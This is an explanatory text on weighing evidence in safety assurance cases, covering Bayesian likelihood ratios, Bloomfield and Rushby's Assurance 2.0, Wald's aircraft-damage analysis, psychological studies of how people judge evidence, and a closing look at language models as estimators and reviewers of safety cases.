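The earlier formula for how much a second item of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, follows from two ways of writing the probability that the claim is true and both items occur:

P(C|E₁,E₂) × P(E₂|E₁) × P(E₁) = P(E₂|C,E₁) × P(C|E₁) × P(E₁)

Cancelling P(E₁) and rearranging gives

P(C|E₁,E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C,E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

After the 4,603 failure-free demands, with w = 0.05, an assessor who initially considered a fault-free system and one with a pfd of 0.001 equally likely is 94.4% confident that the system is fault-free. Another 4,603 demands will certainly produce no failures if it is, and have an 84% chance of producing none if it isn't, because most of the remaining doubt is about the oracle or the test demands. P(E₂|E₁) is therefore 0.991, and a second failure-free record multiplies the confidence by only 1/0.991, or 1.009.

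Suppose the engineers instead use static analysis that doesn't depend on the oracle or the test demands, and that it gives clean reports to 90% of fault-free programs and 30% of faulty ones, the same rates as the careful inspection team. Then P(E₂|E₁) is 0.866, so a clean report multiplies the confidence by 0.9/0.866, or about 1.039.

The engineers could also test the oracle on known failures. The table assumes that bad oracles account for all of w, that a good oracle always passes this test, and that a bad one passes 10% of the time.

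| Second item of evidence | Likelihood ratio given the first | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4,603 more failure-free demands | 1.19 | 95.2% |
| A billion more failure-free demands | 1.19 | 95.2% |
| Clean static analysis | 3 | 98.1% |
| Successful oracle check | 4.1 | 98.6% |

Static analysis would have been much weaker evidence than the first batch of tests, but it is stronger evidence than any second batch. The oracle check reduces w to 0.005, which raises the ceiling from 20 to 200 and makes further testing worthwhile again.

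The correct likelihood ratio for the two batches of tests together is just under 20. An analyst who treated the batches as independent would count the same evidence about the oracle twice, multiply 16.8 by 16.8 to get a ratio of about 280, and put the remaining doubt at 0.35% instead of 4.8%.

Different kinds of evidence can overlap too. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a program has no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods miss problems independently, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If static analysis removes only concerns that testing has already removed, the doubt stays at 5%. The range is wider when each piece of evidence is weak. Two pieces that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49% to 98%, with 74% if they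 are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the independence of testing and static analysis as a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that claim. If confidence in independence is 90%, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. This is too low, since testing alone gave 95% confidence and would still do so if the static analysis were redundant. Counting the redundant case at 95% gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

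### Bayesian networks

When several items of evidence depend on the same assumptions, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows from each node to those it directly affects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that affect it. Software can then calculate how learning about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

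In the example, a specification affects both the system and the test oracle, which together affect the test result. The specification is correct with probability 99%. If it is, the system is correct with probability 99% and the oracle with probability 95%. If the specification is wrong, these probabilities fall to 50% and 2%.

The oracle is therefore wrong about 6% of the time overall, but 36% of the time when the system is incorrect, because a wrong specification often causes errors in both. The 36% figure is the relevant one for w, which is a probability given that the claim is false. An assessor who used the 6% figure would set the ceiling far too high.

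Bloomfield and Rushby then require the engineers to show, before testing, that the specification is testable, which makes a good oracle more likely. They report that this reduces an incorrect system's chance of passing from 33% to 13%. The likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 3.0 to 7.5 without more tests.

These percentages don't follow from their table, in which an incorrect system never has more than a 30% chance of passing. With the table's values, the chance falls from about 14% to 8% and the likelihood ratio rises from about 7 to 13, which is still a substantial improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked" the probabilities "from the air". They value such networks mainly for "what if" experiments that show which assumptions matter.

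### Two lines of argument

Some standards recommend two separate arguments for the same claim. A British defence standard, for example, suggested that one could use a logical proof that the software is correct and the other statistical testing. Engineers use differently designed components to make a system more reliable, and Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked whether diverse arguments could similarly increase confidence in a claim.

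Littlewood and Wright examined this question with a Bayesian network. The claim is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than 0.001. One argument for it relies on a run of failure-free tests, which may be misleading if the oracle is wrong. The other relies on a formal verification that the system matches its specification, which may be misleading if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

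In the most favourable example, each line alone leaves a doubt of 12%. The two together leave 4.5%, which is more than the 1.4% given by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

The example also depends on believing that the oracle is more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%). This is odd, because one would expect mistakes in the specification to spread to the oracle. Reversing this association while keeping the overall doubt about each the same leaves a combined doubt of about 9%. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, where the two doubts are positively correlated, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

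Adding a second line of argument can reduce confidence in a claim. In one example, the assessor starts with 80.0% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%.

This happens because the assessor believes that very few systems are perfect and that verification against a correct specification rejects almost all imperfect ones. The system therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing if the specification is correct, but is certain to pass if the specification is wrong. Passing raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to 3.9%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too.

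Without the tests, verification is still worthwhile, because it replaces the original 20% doubt about the system with a smaller doubt about the specification. But the tests had already removed nearly all of the original doubt, so verification after them adds little except the doubt about the specification.

Littlewood and Wright found this example by numerical search and concede that some of the beliefs in it look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the same effect. They also searched for the reverse, where failure-free tests reduce the confidence gained from a supportive verification, but didn't find an example. In one case, though, 19,921 failure-free tests raised that confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

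## Rewriting a claim to fit its evidence

When evidence supports a claim only weakly, engineers can look for better evidence, such as a check on the test oracle, or change the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do both in the main example of their manifesto, an argument that uses a test report to show that a protection system is reliable. They revise the argument four times, each time in response to a doubt about the previous version.

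### Five versions of one argument

In the first version, the analyst attaches the test report directly to a claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below, say, 0.001 with 99% confidence. The analyst justifies this only by referring to the theory of statistical testing. A reviewer may doubt what happened in the tests, or may accept the results but doubt that the theory applies to them. Both doubts concern the same step, so the analyst can't easily answer them separately.

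The second version divides this step in two. The report supports only the fact that the system passed N tests, and a second step leads from that fact to the pfd. This second step has a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and the analyst has applied it correctly. The side-claim needs its own evidence, for example that the engineers drew the test demands from the operational profile.

Once the fact is stated on its own, a reviewer can ask whether an unreliable system would also have passed N tests. It would if failures were left out of the count, so in the third version the fact becomes "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". If the log contains a failure, the analyst has to use a different calculation that allows for it.

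The third version also limits what the 99% covers. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from our ignorance of it. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has aleatoric uncertainty. If we don't know whether the coin is fair, there is epistemic uncertainty too. The 99% accounts for the chance that a bad system happened to receive demands it could handle, but not for the chance that the oracle was wrong.

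In the fourth version, the analyst lists the doubts about the testing and turns each into a claim that needs evidence: the oracle is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the software they will install. The analyst also adds a side-claim that nothing else could have spoiled the tests. The argument now has one branch for the statistics and another for the conduct of the tests.

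Good record-keeping can supply some of the evidence for the second branch. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest packaging test results with details of the oracle, the test suite and the versions of the requirements and software, and protecting the package with a cryptographic checksum. Any later change to the package will change the checksum.

The fifth version combines the test results and the doubts about the oracle and procedure in a Bayesian network. This may justify more confidence than cautious rules of thumb would, but it raises new doubts about whether the experts' probabilities are valid and whether they would give the same ones again. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can seldom obtain all the probabilities such a network needs. They also aren't sure they have thought of every doubt, so they add a claim labelled "other doubts" and leave it without evidence to show that the argument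 has a gap.

### Measured and useful claims

A theory has to connect the measured claim, "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", to the useful claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001. Here, it is the theory of statistical testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby give another example from software testing. Engineers write tests from a program's requirements, run them, and record which parts of the program the tests exercised. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding coverage standard, requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

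Suppose a program opens a valve if A is true and either B or C is true. A, B and C have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result on its own. The valve opens when A and B are true and C is false. It stays shut if the engineers make only A false or only B false. If they keep A true and B false and make C true, it opens again.

The measured claim is "we did requirements-based testing and achieved MC/DC coverage", and the useful claim is "we have no unreachable code". The theory connecting them is that no test can run unreachable code, so any such code would leave a gap in the coverage. Full coverage is therefore very improbable if the useful claim is false, provided that the measuring tool works and the engineers measured the same program they will install.

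The words "requirements-based" matter more when engineers use coverage to argue that a program has no unintended functions. Suppose a programmer has left in a maintenance feature that no requirement mentions. Tests written from the requirements probably won't run it, so coverage will be incomplete. But if the engineers write an extra test just to fill the gap, they will reach full coverage with the feature still there. Without the words "requirements-based", a measured claim of "full coverage" would be true whether or not the program had the feature, and would be as weak as "passed N tests".

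Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to develop and check such theories outside the safety case, so that each case has to show only that the theory applies. They illustrate this with an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a father must decide whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Tim has met all the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual.

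The father can check all four facts, but whether they show that Tim is a safe driver depends on what researchers know about young men's driving. If Tim got his licence last month, for instance, he would probably have had no accidents even if he were a bad driver.

### Bullet holes in returning aircraft

Comparing a measured claim with a useful one can reveal that one of them is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of the US Army Air Force asking statisticians during the Second World War where to add armour to its aircraft. They give these figures for aircraft that had returned from combat:

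| Part of aircraft | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of aircraft | 1.8 |

Of the three named parts, the fuselage has the most holes for its size. This seems to support the useful claim that armouring the fuselage would save the most aircraft. The natural measured claim is "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage", so the argument still needs a link from damage to survival.

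All the holes were in aircraft that had survived, so the measured claim should be that the fuselage can survive more damage than any other part. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that aircraft with heavy engine damage didn't return, so the engines need the armour.

Popular accounts credit this advice to Abraham Wald, a statistician in the group that the military consulted. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, gives the hits and areas behind these figures, but describes the example as hypothetical. In it, 359 of 400 aircraft return from a mission, with 202 hits between them. The engines have 39 hits on 35 square feet (1.11 per square foot), and the fuselage has 78 hits on 45 square feet (1.73 per square foot).

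Wald first estimates q, the probability that an aircraft survives a single hit, assuming that earlier hits make no difference. If 68 aircraft return with one hit, about 68/q must have received one. Similarly, 29 return with two hits, 12 with three and 10 with four. Another 240 return without a hit, so if only hits bring aircraft down, the other 160 must all have received at least one:

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

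The solution is q = 0.85, so an average hit brings down an aircraft 15% of the time. Wald then compares each part's share of the holes with its share of the area. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but have 19.3% of the holes, so the probability of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. An engine hit is therefore fatal 39% of the time, compared with 15% for the fuel system, 5% for the fuselage and 2% for the rest of the aircraft.

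This calculation needs the side-claim that hits land on each part in proportion to its area, which Bloomfield and Rushby's version leaves out. Wald points out that damage to returning aircraft can't establish this, because finding every hole in one part could mean either that the enemy never hit the other parts or that every hit on them was fatal. He suggests finding the pattern of hits from the known spread of the guns' fire or by firing dummy bullets at an aircraft. If the engines received only 19.3% of the hits, an engine hit would be no more dangerous than an average one.

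The popular story about Wald goes further than the evidence. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found only two sources for Wald's work on aircraft damage: the memoranda, and two vague passages in a memoir by his colleague W. Allen Wallis that don't mention Wald by name. Casselman writes that Wald never told the military what to do. This is nearly right, but Wald did mention that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor".

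In the same memorandum's second hypothetical example, the best place for armour depends on the weapon. A machine-gun hit is fatal 19% of the time on the forward fuselage, where the pilots sit, and 14% of the time on an engine. A hit from a 20-millimetre cannon shell is fatal 8% of the time on the forward fuselage and 53% of the time on an engine.

Casselman accepts more of the story in a postscript. Wallis later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had good evidence for assuming that hits were spread evenly over the aircraft. Analysts used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. However, *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traced the familiar picture of an aircraft covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005 and showed it in talks about web design.

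### Supporting every part of a claim

A useful claim often has several parts, and evidence for one part can look like evidence for the whole. In the earlier card example, learning that a card is an ace supports "ace of hearts" but not "red". The likelihood ratio for "ace of hearts" is 17, because an ace is certain if the claim is true and has probability 3/51 if the claim is false. For "red" the ratio is 1, because red and black cards are equally likely to be aces. The evidence supports only the "ace" part of "ace of hearts".

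The same thing can happen in the reactor case. A thorough check of the oracle supports the combined claim that the oracle is sound and the engineers tested the right version of the software, but it gives no reason to believe they tested the right version. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby require convincing support for each part.

### A procedure for choosing and assessing evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise their advice on evidence in a paragraph that amounts to the following steps:

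1. Look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.
2. If several kinds of evidence are available, choose kinds that would be unlikely to occur together unless the claim were true.
3. State the claim at the useful level, and make sure that a suitable theory connects it to what the engineers can measure.
4. Prefer evidence that bears directly on the claim to evidence that needs a delicate inference.
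5. If the claim has several parts, check that some of the evidence supports each part.
6. Calculate a confirmation measure. Keynes's is convenient because its two forms should give the same answer, so a difference between them reveals inconsistent judgements. Try out different numbers to find a sensible threshold.
7. Consider counterclaims, and use a measure such as Good's to assess how well the evidence discriminates between them and the claim.

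Assessors don't have to follow these steps in order. In the statistical-testing case, considering the counterclaim led the analyst to rewrite the measured claim. After such a change, an assessor should return to step 3.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't want assessors to treat the numbers in steps 6 and 7 as a rigid test. They suggest experts could choose from a few phrases, such as "neutral", "confident" and "very confident", which a tool would convert to probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, the posterior is 1.8 times the prior. They call this result on Keynes's measure "rather lukewarm" and would then try Good's measure.

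That judgement is harsh, because a claim that starts at 0.5 can't become more than twice as probable. On Good's measure, the same change is a likelihood ratio of 9. An assessor who sets a threshold for Keynes's measure in step 6 should therefore vary it with the prior.

### Claims chosen after the results

Someone who rewrites a claim after seeing the results can choose one that the results happen to fit. Suppose engineers test a protection system on 20 types of accident, with 230 demands of each type, and its true failure rate is 1 in 100 demands for every type. The system has no failures in the small pipe break tests, so the engineers narrow their claim to "the system is reliable for small pipe breaks" and report only those 230 demands.

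If they had chosen small pipe breaks before the tests, this system would have had a 10% chance of a clean record on them. Because they chose afterwards, they needed a clean record on only one of the 20 types, and the system had an 88% chance of that. A fault-free system would have a clean record in either case, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the system being fault-free falls from about 10 to 1.1.

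Wald's example has a milder version of the problem. Of all possible death rates for engine hits, 39% best fits the number of engine holes. It makes that number 24 times as probable as it would be if engine hits were no deadlier than others. If an analyst had predicted only that the engines' share of the holes would be smaller than their share of the area, and had considered every smaller share equally plausible, the likelihood ratio would be about 6 instead of 24.

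The changes to the statistical-testing case are easier to defend. "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures" is stricter than "passed N tests", so a bad system is less likely to satisfy it. The analyst also kept the original claim about the pfd, whereas the engineers in the pipe-break example dropped the accidents on which the system had failed. In the aircraft example, the reason for the change was that the examiners could inspect only returning aircraft, which was true whatever they found.

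Assurance 2.0 also has some general safeguards. A theory that specialists have already reviewed restricts which useful claims an analyst can draw from a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could build a "countercase" arguing that the main claim is false. In the pipe-break example, this team would look for the other 19 sets of results and find about 44 failures.

These safeguards depend on reviewers being able to see all the results and earlier versions of the claim. The FDA expects drug firms to set the number of retests in advance, but the seven steps don't require engineers to record a claim before testing. Adding this requirement would let a reviewer see which claims came before the tests. Engineers could still correct a badly worded claim later, but they would have to explain why.

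### Claims too narrow for the decision

A claim can also become too precise to help anyone decide. The engineers may be almost certain that one version of the software completed 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, but the operators need to know whether the installed system will protect the reactor for years. According to the nuclear regulators' common position, which ONR publishes, it is widely accepted that a safety assessment of software can't be limited to verifying and testing the finished product. AI developers face a similar problem when they narrow a safety claim to the tasks they have tested.

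Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a narrow claim is only one part of the tree. If the evidence supports only a weaker claim, they keep the original claim above it and add another claim to cover the difference. In the pipe-break example, the added claim would be that the system is also reliable for the other 19 types of accident. The added claim shows reviewers what is missing, but the engineers still have to find evidence for it, and in this example the evidence counts against it.

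Sometimes a weaker claim is enough for the decision. Engineers grade safety systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a system that acts only on demand, SIL 3 requires a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, and SIL 2 requires one below 0.01. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets SIL 3 might become 99% confident that it is better than SIL 2, with some further modelling and assumptions. The assessor could then make a pessimistic assumption about the remaining 1%.

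The most pessimistic assumption is that the system always fails if the claim is false. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then at most

SIL 3 with 90% confidence: 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.101

SIL 2 with 99% confidence: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.020

The weaker claim therefore guarantees a probability of failure five times lower, because most of the risk in the first calculation comes from the 10% doubt. But neither claim is enough if the plant needs a probability of 0.001. The engineers would then have to find more evidence or redesign the plant so that it relies less on this system.

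## How well people judge the weight of evidence

Some likelihoods in a safety case can be calculated. For example, a system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without failing. But no formula gives the chance that an unsound oracle would have passed its checks, so someone has to estimate it.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect some readers to doubt that people can judge the weight of evidence. They reply that confirmation measures are easy for assessors because they match "inbuilt human faculties for the weighing of evidence". They would let assessors make these judgements informally and refine them with numerical "what if" trials.

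Suppose an assessor says that a clean record would be certain if the claim were true, but "unlikely" if it were false. If the claim had a 50% probability beforehand, the clean record raises it to 99% if "unlikely" means 1%, to 95% if it means 5%, and to 83% if it means 20%. By trying several values, the assessor can see how much the result depends on the meaning of "unlikely", but not which value is right.

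### Linda and the disease test

Bloomfield and Rushby defend human judgement with two examples that psychologists usually cite against it. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, 80–90% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

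The other example is a test for a disease that affects 1% of a population. The test detects every case, but 10% of healthy people also test positive. Of 1,000 people, the 10 with the disease test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. A person who tests positive therefore has a 10/109 chance of having the disease, or about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people's estimates of this chance average 85%.

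The standard explanation is that people are bad at probability. In the disease test, they overlook the base rate (the 1% prior). Bloomfield and Rushby favour a rival explanation, that people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim even when asked for its probability.

Invented numbers show how this would work for Linda. Suppose 2% of women her age are bank tellers and 0.4% are feminist bank tellers. Among women who fit her description, suppose 2% are also bank tellers, but 1.6% are feminist bank tellers. The description quadruples the probability of "feminist bank teller" but doesn't change the probability of "bank teller". It therefore supports the combined claim more on every confirmation measure, even though that claim is still the less probable of the two.

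The rival explanation is harder to apply to the disease test, because its prediction depends on which measure is used. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure gives 0.82, very close to the average answer. But Eells's measure and Z both give only 0.08. In experiments by Rusconi et al., Z matched people's sense of the value of evidence better than Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure did. People may also reach a high answer without any notion of support, by subtracting the 10% false positives from 100%.

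Even if the rival explanation is right, someone who gives a measure of support when asked for a probability has given the wrong number. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. They want assessors to state whether they are judging support or probability, and to apply Bayes' rule to representative numbers in cases like the disease test.

### Is the Linda answer really a mistake?

People might rank the statements as they do because they misunderstand the question. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews three possible misunderstandings and the experiments designed to remove them.

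Experimenters changed the question to make it harder to misread. They added "bank teller who isn't a feminist" as a separate option, in case people took "bank teller" to mean that. They had people bet real money, in case people took "probable" to mean "plausible". They also reminded people that both events had to happen for the bet to pay, in case people misread "and". Each change reduced the number of mistakes, but most people still made them.

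Some evidence suggests that people sense a problem with their wrong answers. In *Biased but in Doubt*, 147 people got only 24% of Linda-type problems right, compared with almost 96% of similar problems in which the description didn't favour the wrong answer. Their confidence was about 10% lower on the Linda-type problems, even when they answered wrongly.

The support explanation makes a prediction that experimenters can test. An added detail can be very probable without the evidence supporting it at all. In a 2013 experiment by Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selene Russo, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements:

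- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Participants agreed that O., who had a violin degree, was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everybody owns an umbrella. Yet 83% of those who chose a conjunction chose the one with music lessons, which the violin degree supports. If they were just combining probabilities badly, they should have preferred the one with the umbrella. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the mistaken answers added that the person could ski and 21% that the person had a driving licence.

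This is good evidence that support affects the answers, but support may not be the only cause. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* attributes the fallacy both to support and to a habit of averaging the probabilities of the two parts. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that no explanation is generally accepted yet.

Experts make this mistake too. In 2018, Crupi and colleagues gave 82 experienced internists the case of a man with chronic anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited blood condition, typically makes the cells smaller, and alcoholism typically makes them larger. Either alone fits the result badly, but together they explain it. Of the internists, 68% ranked "thalassaemia trait and alcoholism" as more probable than thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it as more probable than alcoholism, and 49% did both. The combination does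 explain the blood test better, but it can't be more probable than either of its parts.

### Judging support and judging probability

If people naturally weigh evidence, they should be better at judging its impact than at judging the resulting probability. *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence* (2016) compares the two. Tentori, Chater and Crupi first surveyed 100 female and 100 male students at University College London, asking whether they had a driving licence, could ski, liked cigars and so on. The answers gave the true probability of each fact for a male or female student, and the true impact of learning the student's sex.

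New participants from the same university then judged probability and impact for 56 combinations. For example, they judged how probable it was that a male student liked cigars, and how much his being male affected the credibility of this. They repeated the task 7 to 10 days later. Their judgements of impact were more accurate than their judgements of probability and changed less between sessions. The judged impact also predicted whether a participant's probability judgement would be too high or too low.

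This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's view, but the participants were working under favourable conditions. They had met hundreds of students of both sexes, whereas few assessors have met many protection systems that turned out to be unreliable. They also judged impact as a whole, without having to supply P(E|not-C), which Good's measure requires.

People's judgements of support also don't follow any of the formulas exactly. Every confirmation measure depends only on the probabilities of the claim and the evidence, separately and together. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson found that people's judgements also depend on second-order probability, which is uncertainty about those probabilities (*Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*).

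The main alternative to the support explanation attributes base-rate neglect to how people reason about causes. In a well-known version of the disease test, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but people often answer between 70% and 90%. Krynski and Tenenbaum found that people came much closer when told that a benign cyst caused the false positives. They concluded that people reason well with numbers they can fit into a causal story.

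Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, point out that the cyst both supplies a cause for the positive test and replaces the vague alternative "no cancer" with a specific one that the test strongly supports. To separate the two effects, they invented a village that chooses 100 men for a parade and then makes 50 of them leaders, who wear red masks. Participants estimated the probability that a man in a red mask was young.

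| Version | In the parade | Chance of becoming a leader | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate favours the young | 70 young, 30 old | 43% young, 67% old | 30 young, 20 old |
| Evidence favours the young | 40 young, 60 old | 75% young, 33% old | 30 young, 20 old |

The right answer is 60% in both versions, and participants could count the leaders in a diagram. Yet the 352 people in the analysis gave significantly higher estimates in the second version, so they gave the mask more weight than the base rate. Their answers also matched their own estimates of the likelihood ratio more closely than they matched the posterior that Bayes' rule would give from their numbers.

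Konuk and colleagues also varied the causal story. In some versions, the men became leaders by planting darts in a bull's back, so age affected success. In others, a bull trampled their staffs at random. When the story gave the evidence a cause, people relied on it even more and answered less accurately. A vivid explanation of how a reliable system produced its test results could have the same effect on a reviewer.

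### Asking about the alternative

To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, people need to know how likely the evidence would be if an alternative were true, and they often don't look for this information. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, gave students problems like this one. A friend lives on Street X or Street Y, in a brick house worth over $100,000. On Street X, 81% of houses are worth over $100,000. The student may uncover one more number: the percentage of houses on Street Y worth over $100,000, the percentage of houses on Street X that are brick, or the percentage of houses on Street Y that are brick.

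Only the first of these completes a likelihood ratio. Of 155 students, 45 asked for the first, 69 asked for the other fact about the same street, and 41 asked for the remaining number. In an earlier study, only 11 of 65 advanced medical students made the recommended choice in both of two similar disease problems, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Psychologists call the tendency to choose other information over the information that completes the ratio pseudodiagnosticity.

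Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) argue in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* that the supposedly irrational choice is often the best one. The students already know that the house is both brick and expensive. If each hidden percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, its average is 50%. Starting from even odds, the 81% therefore raises the probability of Street X to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.50), or about 62%.

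A student who wants to name the right street should look for a number that could change this answer. If only 10% of houses on Street X were brick, the probability of Street Y would rise to 76%. If every house on Street Y were worth over $100,000, the probability of Street Y would rise only to 55%. By Crupi and colleagues' formulas, asking about brick houses on Street X raises the average chance of naming the right street from 62% to 68%, compared with 63% for asking for the recommended number.

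Crupi and colleagues' analysis also predicts that people should switch to asking about the alternative hypothesis when the first number is low. In one experiment, when the first number was 65%, 59% of participants asked for the other fact about the same hypothesis. When it was 35%, 57% asked about the alternative. Crupi and colleagues conclude only that these experiments fail to show that people judge evidence badly, not that they judge it well.

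Their defence doesn't easily apply to a safety case. A reviewer who has to weigh a particular test report needs P(E|not-C) for that report, however useful other evidence might be. The analysis also treats wrong acceptance and wrong rejection as equally bad, but wrongly accepting a protection system is usually much worse.

Another of Doherty and colleagues' experiments put the students in a position closer to that of someone writing a safety case. They knew that a creature from another planet was a Glom and not a Fizo, and had to convince a sceptical colleague. They could see how common four of its features were in each species, eight numbers in all, and could pass on four of those numbers.

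| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 35% | 2.4 |
| B | 92% | 68% | 1.4 |
| C | 41% | 7% | 5.9 |
| D | 75% | 68% | 1.1 |

Only 14 of the 62 students passed along two complete pairs, and 32 passed along no complete pair. The most common selection, made by 18 students, was the three highest numbers for Gloms and the 7% for Fizos. It left out the 41% for feature C, even though that feature is the strongest evidence in the table. Evidence can support a claim even if it is improbable under that claim, as long as it is much less probable under the counterclaim.

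However, this selection is rather persuasive. If the features are independent and the colleague assumes 50% for each missing number, the four numbers give a combined likelihood ratio of about 34 in favour of a Glom. The complete table gives only 21. A reviewer who accepts one-sided numbers from the author of a safety case can be misled in the same way, even if every number is true.

People do much better when they see both likelihoods together. In a study by Skov and Sherman, participants chose which features to ask about to tell Gloms from Fizos. They strongly preferred features such as wearing hula hoops (10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos) to features such as eating iron ore (28% and 32%). Trope and Mackie found that people devised informative questions only when the experimenters specified an alternative. A form or software tool for safety assessors should therefore ask for P(E|C) and P(E|not-C)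 side by side, and name a specific way the claim could be false, such as "the oracle misses timing errors".

Training can help too, but it seems to need feedback. In one experiment that Doherty and colleagues describe, students learned to ask for the matching number only if they had first reached a wrong conclusion and then seen a complete pair. Safety assessors rarely get such feedback, because a system they wrongly judged reliable may run for years without facing a demand that would reveal their mistake.

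### Scoring evidence against competing hypotheses

To make themselves consider alternatives, intelligence analysts can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. They draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A report that a system passed N tests would be consistent with the system being either reliable or unreliable, so the table would show that the report can't distinguish between the two.

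The table still allows confirmation bias, because marking items as consistent or inconsistent does little to stop analysts from giving more weight to items that favour the hypothesis they already prefer. Two analysts may do this even when they agree on which hypothesis each item favours.

Unlike this method, confirmation measures use the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, which keeps information that is lost when an assessor only marks the evidence "consistent". But they share the method's weakness of relying on inputs from a biased assessor.

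### Language models as estimators

Another option is to have language models make the estimates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In their version, language models play all the experts. They used it to estimate probabilities for an argument that an AI system cannot seriously help cyberattackers.

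They were mainly concerned that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's subjective probabilities or see the reasoning behind them. Anyone with the same models and prompts can rerun a panel of models and read what each one wrote. Barrett and colleagues say the method is worth investigating further, and concede that confidence is still hard to quantify.

A reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Models trained on much the same text may make the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose every member of a panel estimates a 1% chance that a bad system would get a clean record, but the true chance is 5%. The panel would then allow a likelihood ratio of up to 100 when the real limit is 20, and adding more members wouldn't reduce the error.

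Researchers can check a panel's forecasts of public events against what happens. Checking the panel's estimate of P(E|not-C) in a safety case is much harder, because it would take many similar systems that were later found to be unsafe. Accurate forecasts on other subjects would be some reason to trust the panel, but the assessor would have to argue that the skill transfers to safety cases.

Models can also review a safety case without giving probabilities. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and gave advice too general to be very useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers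 were still needed.

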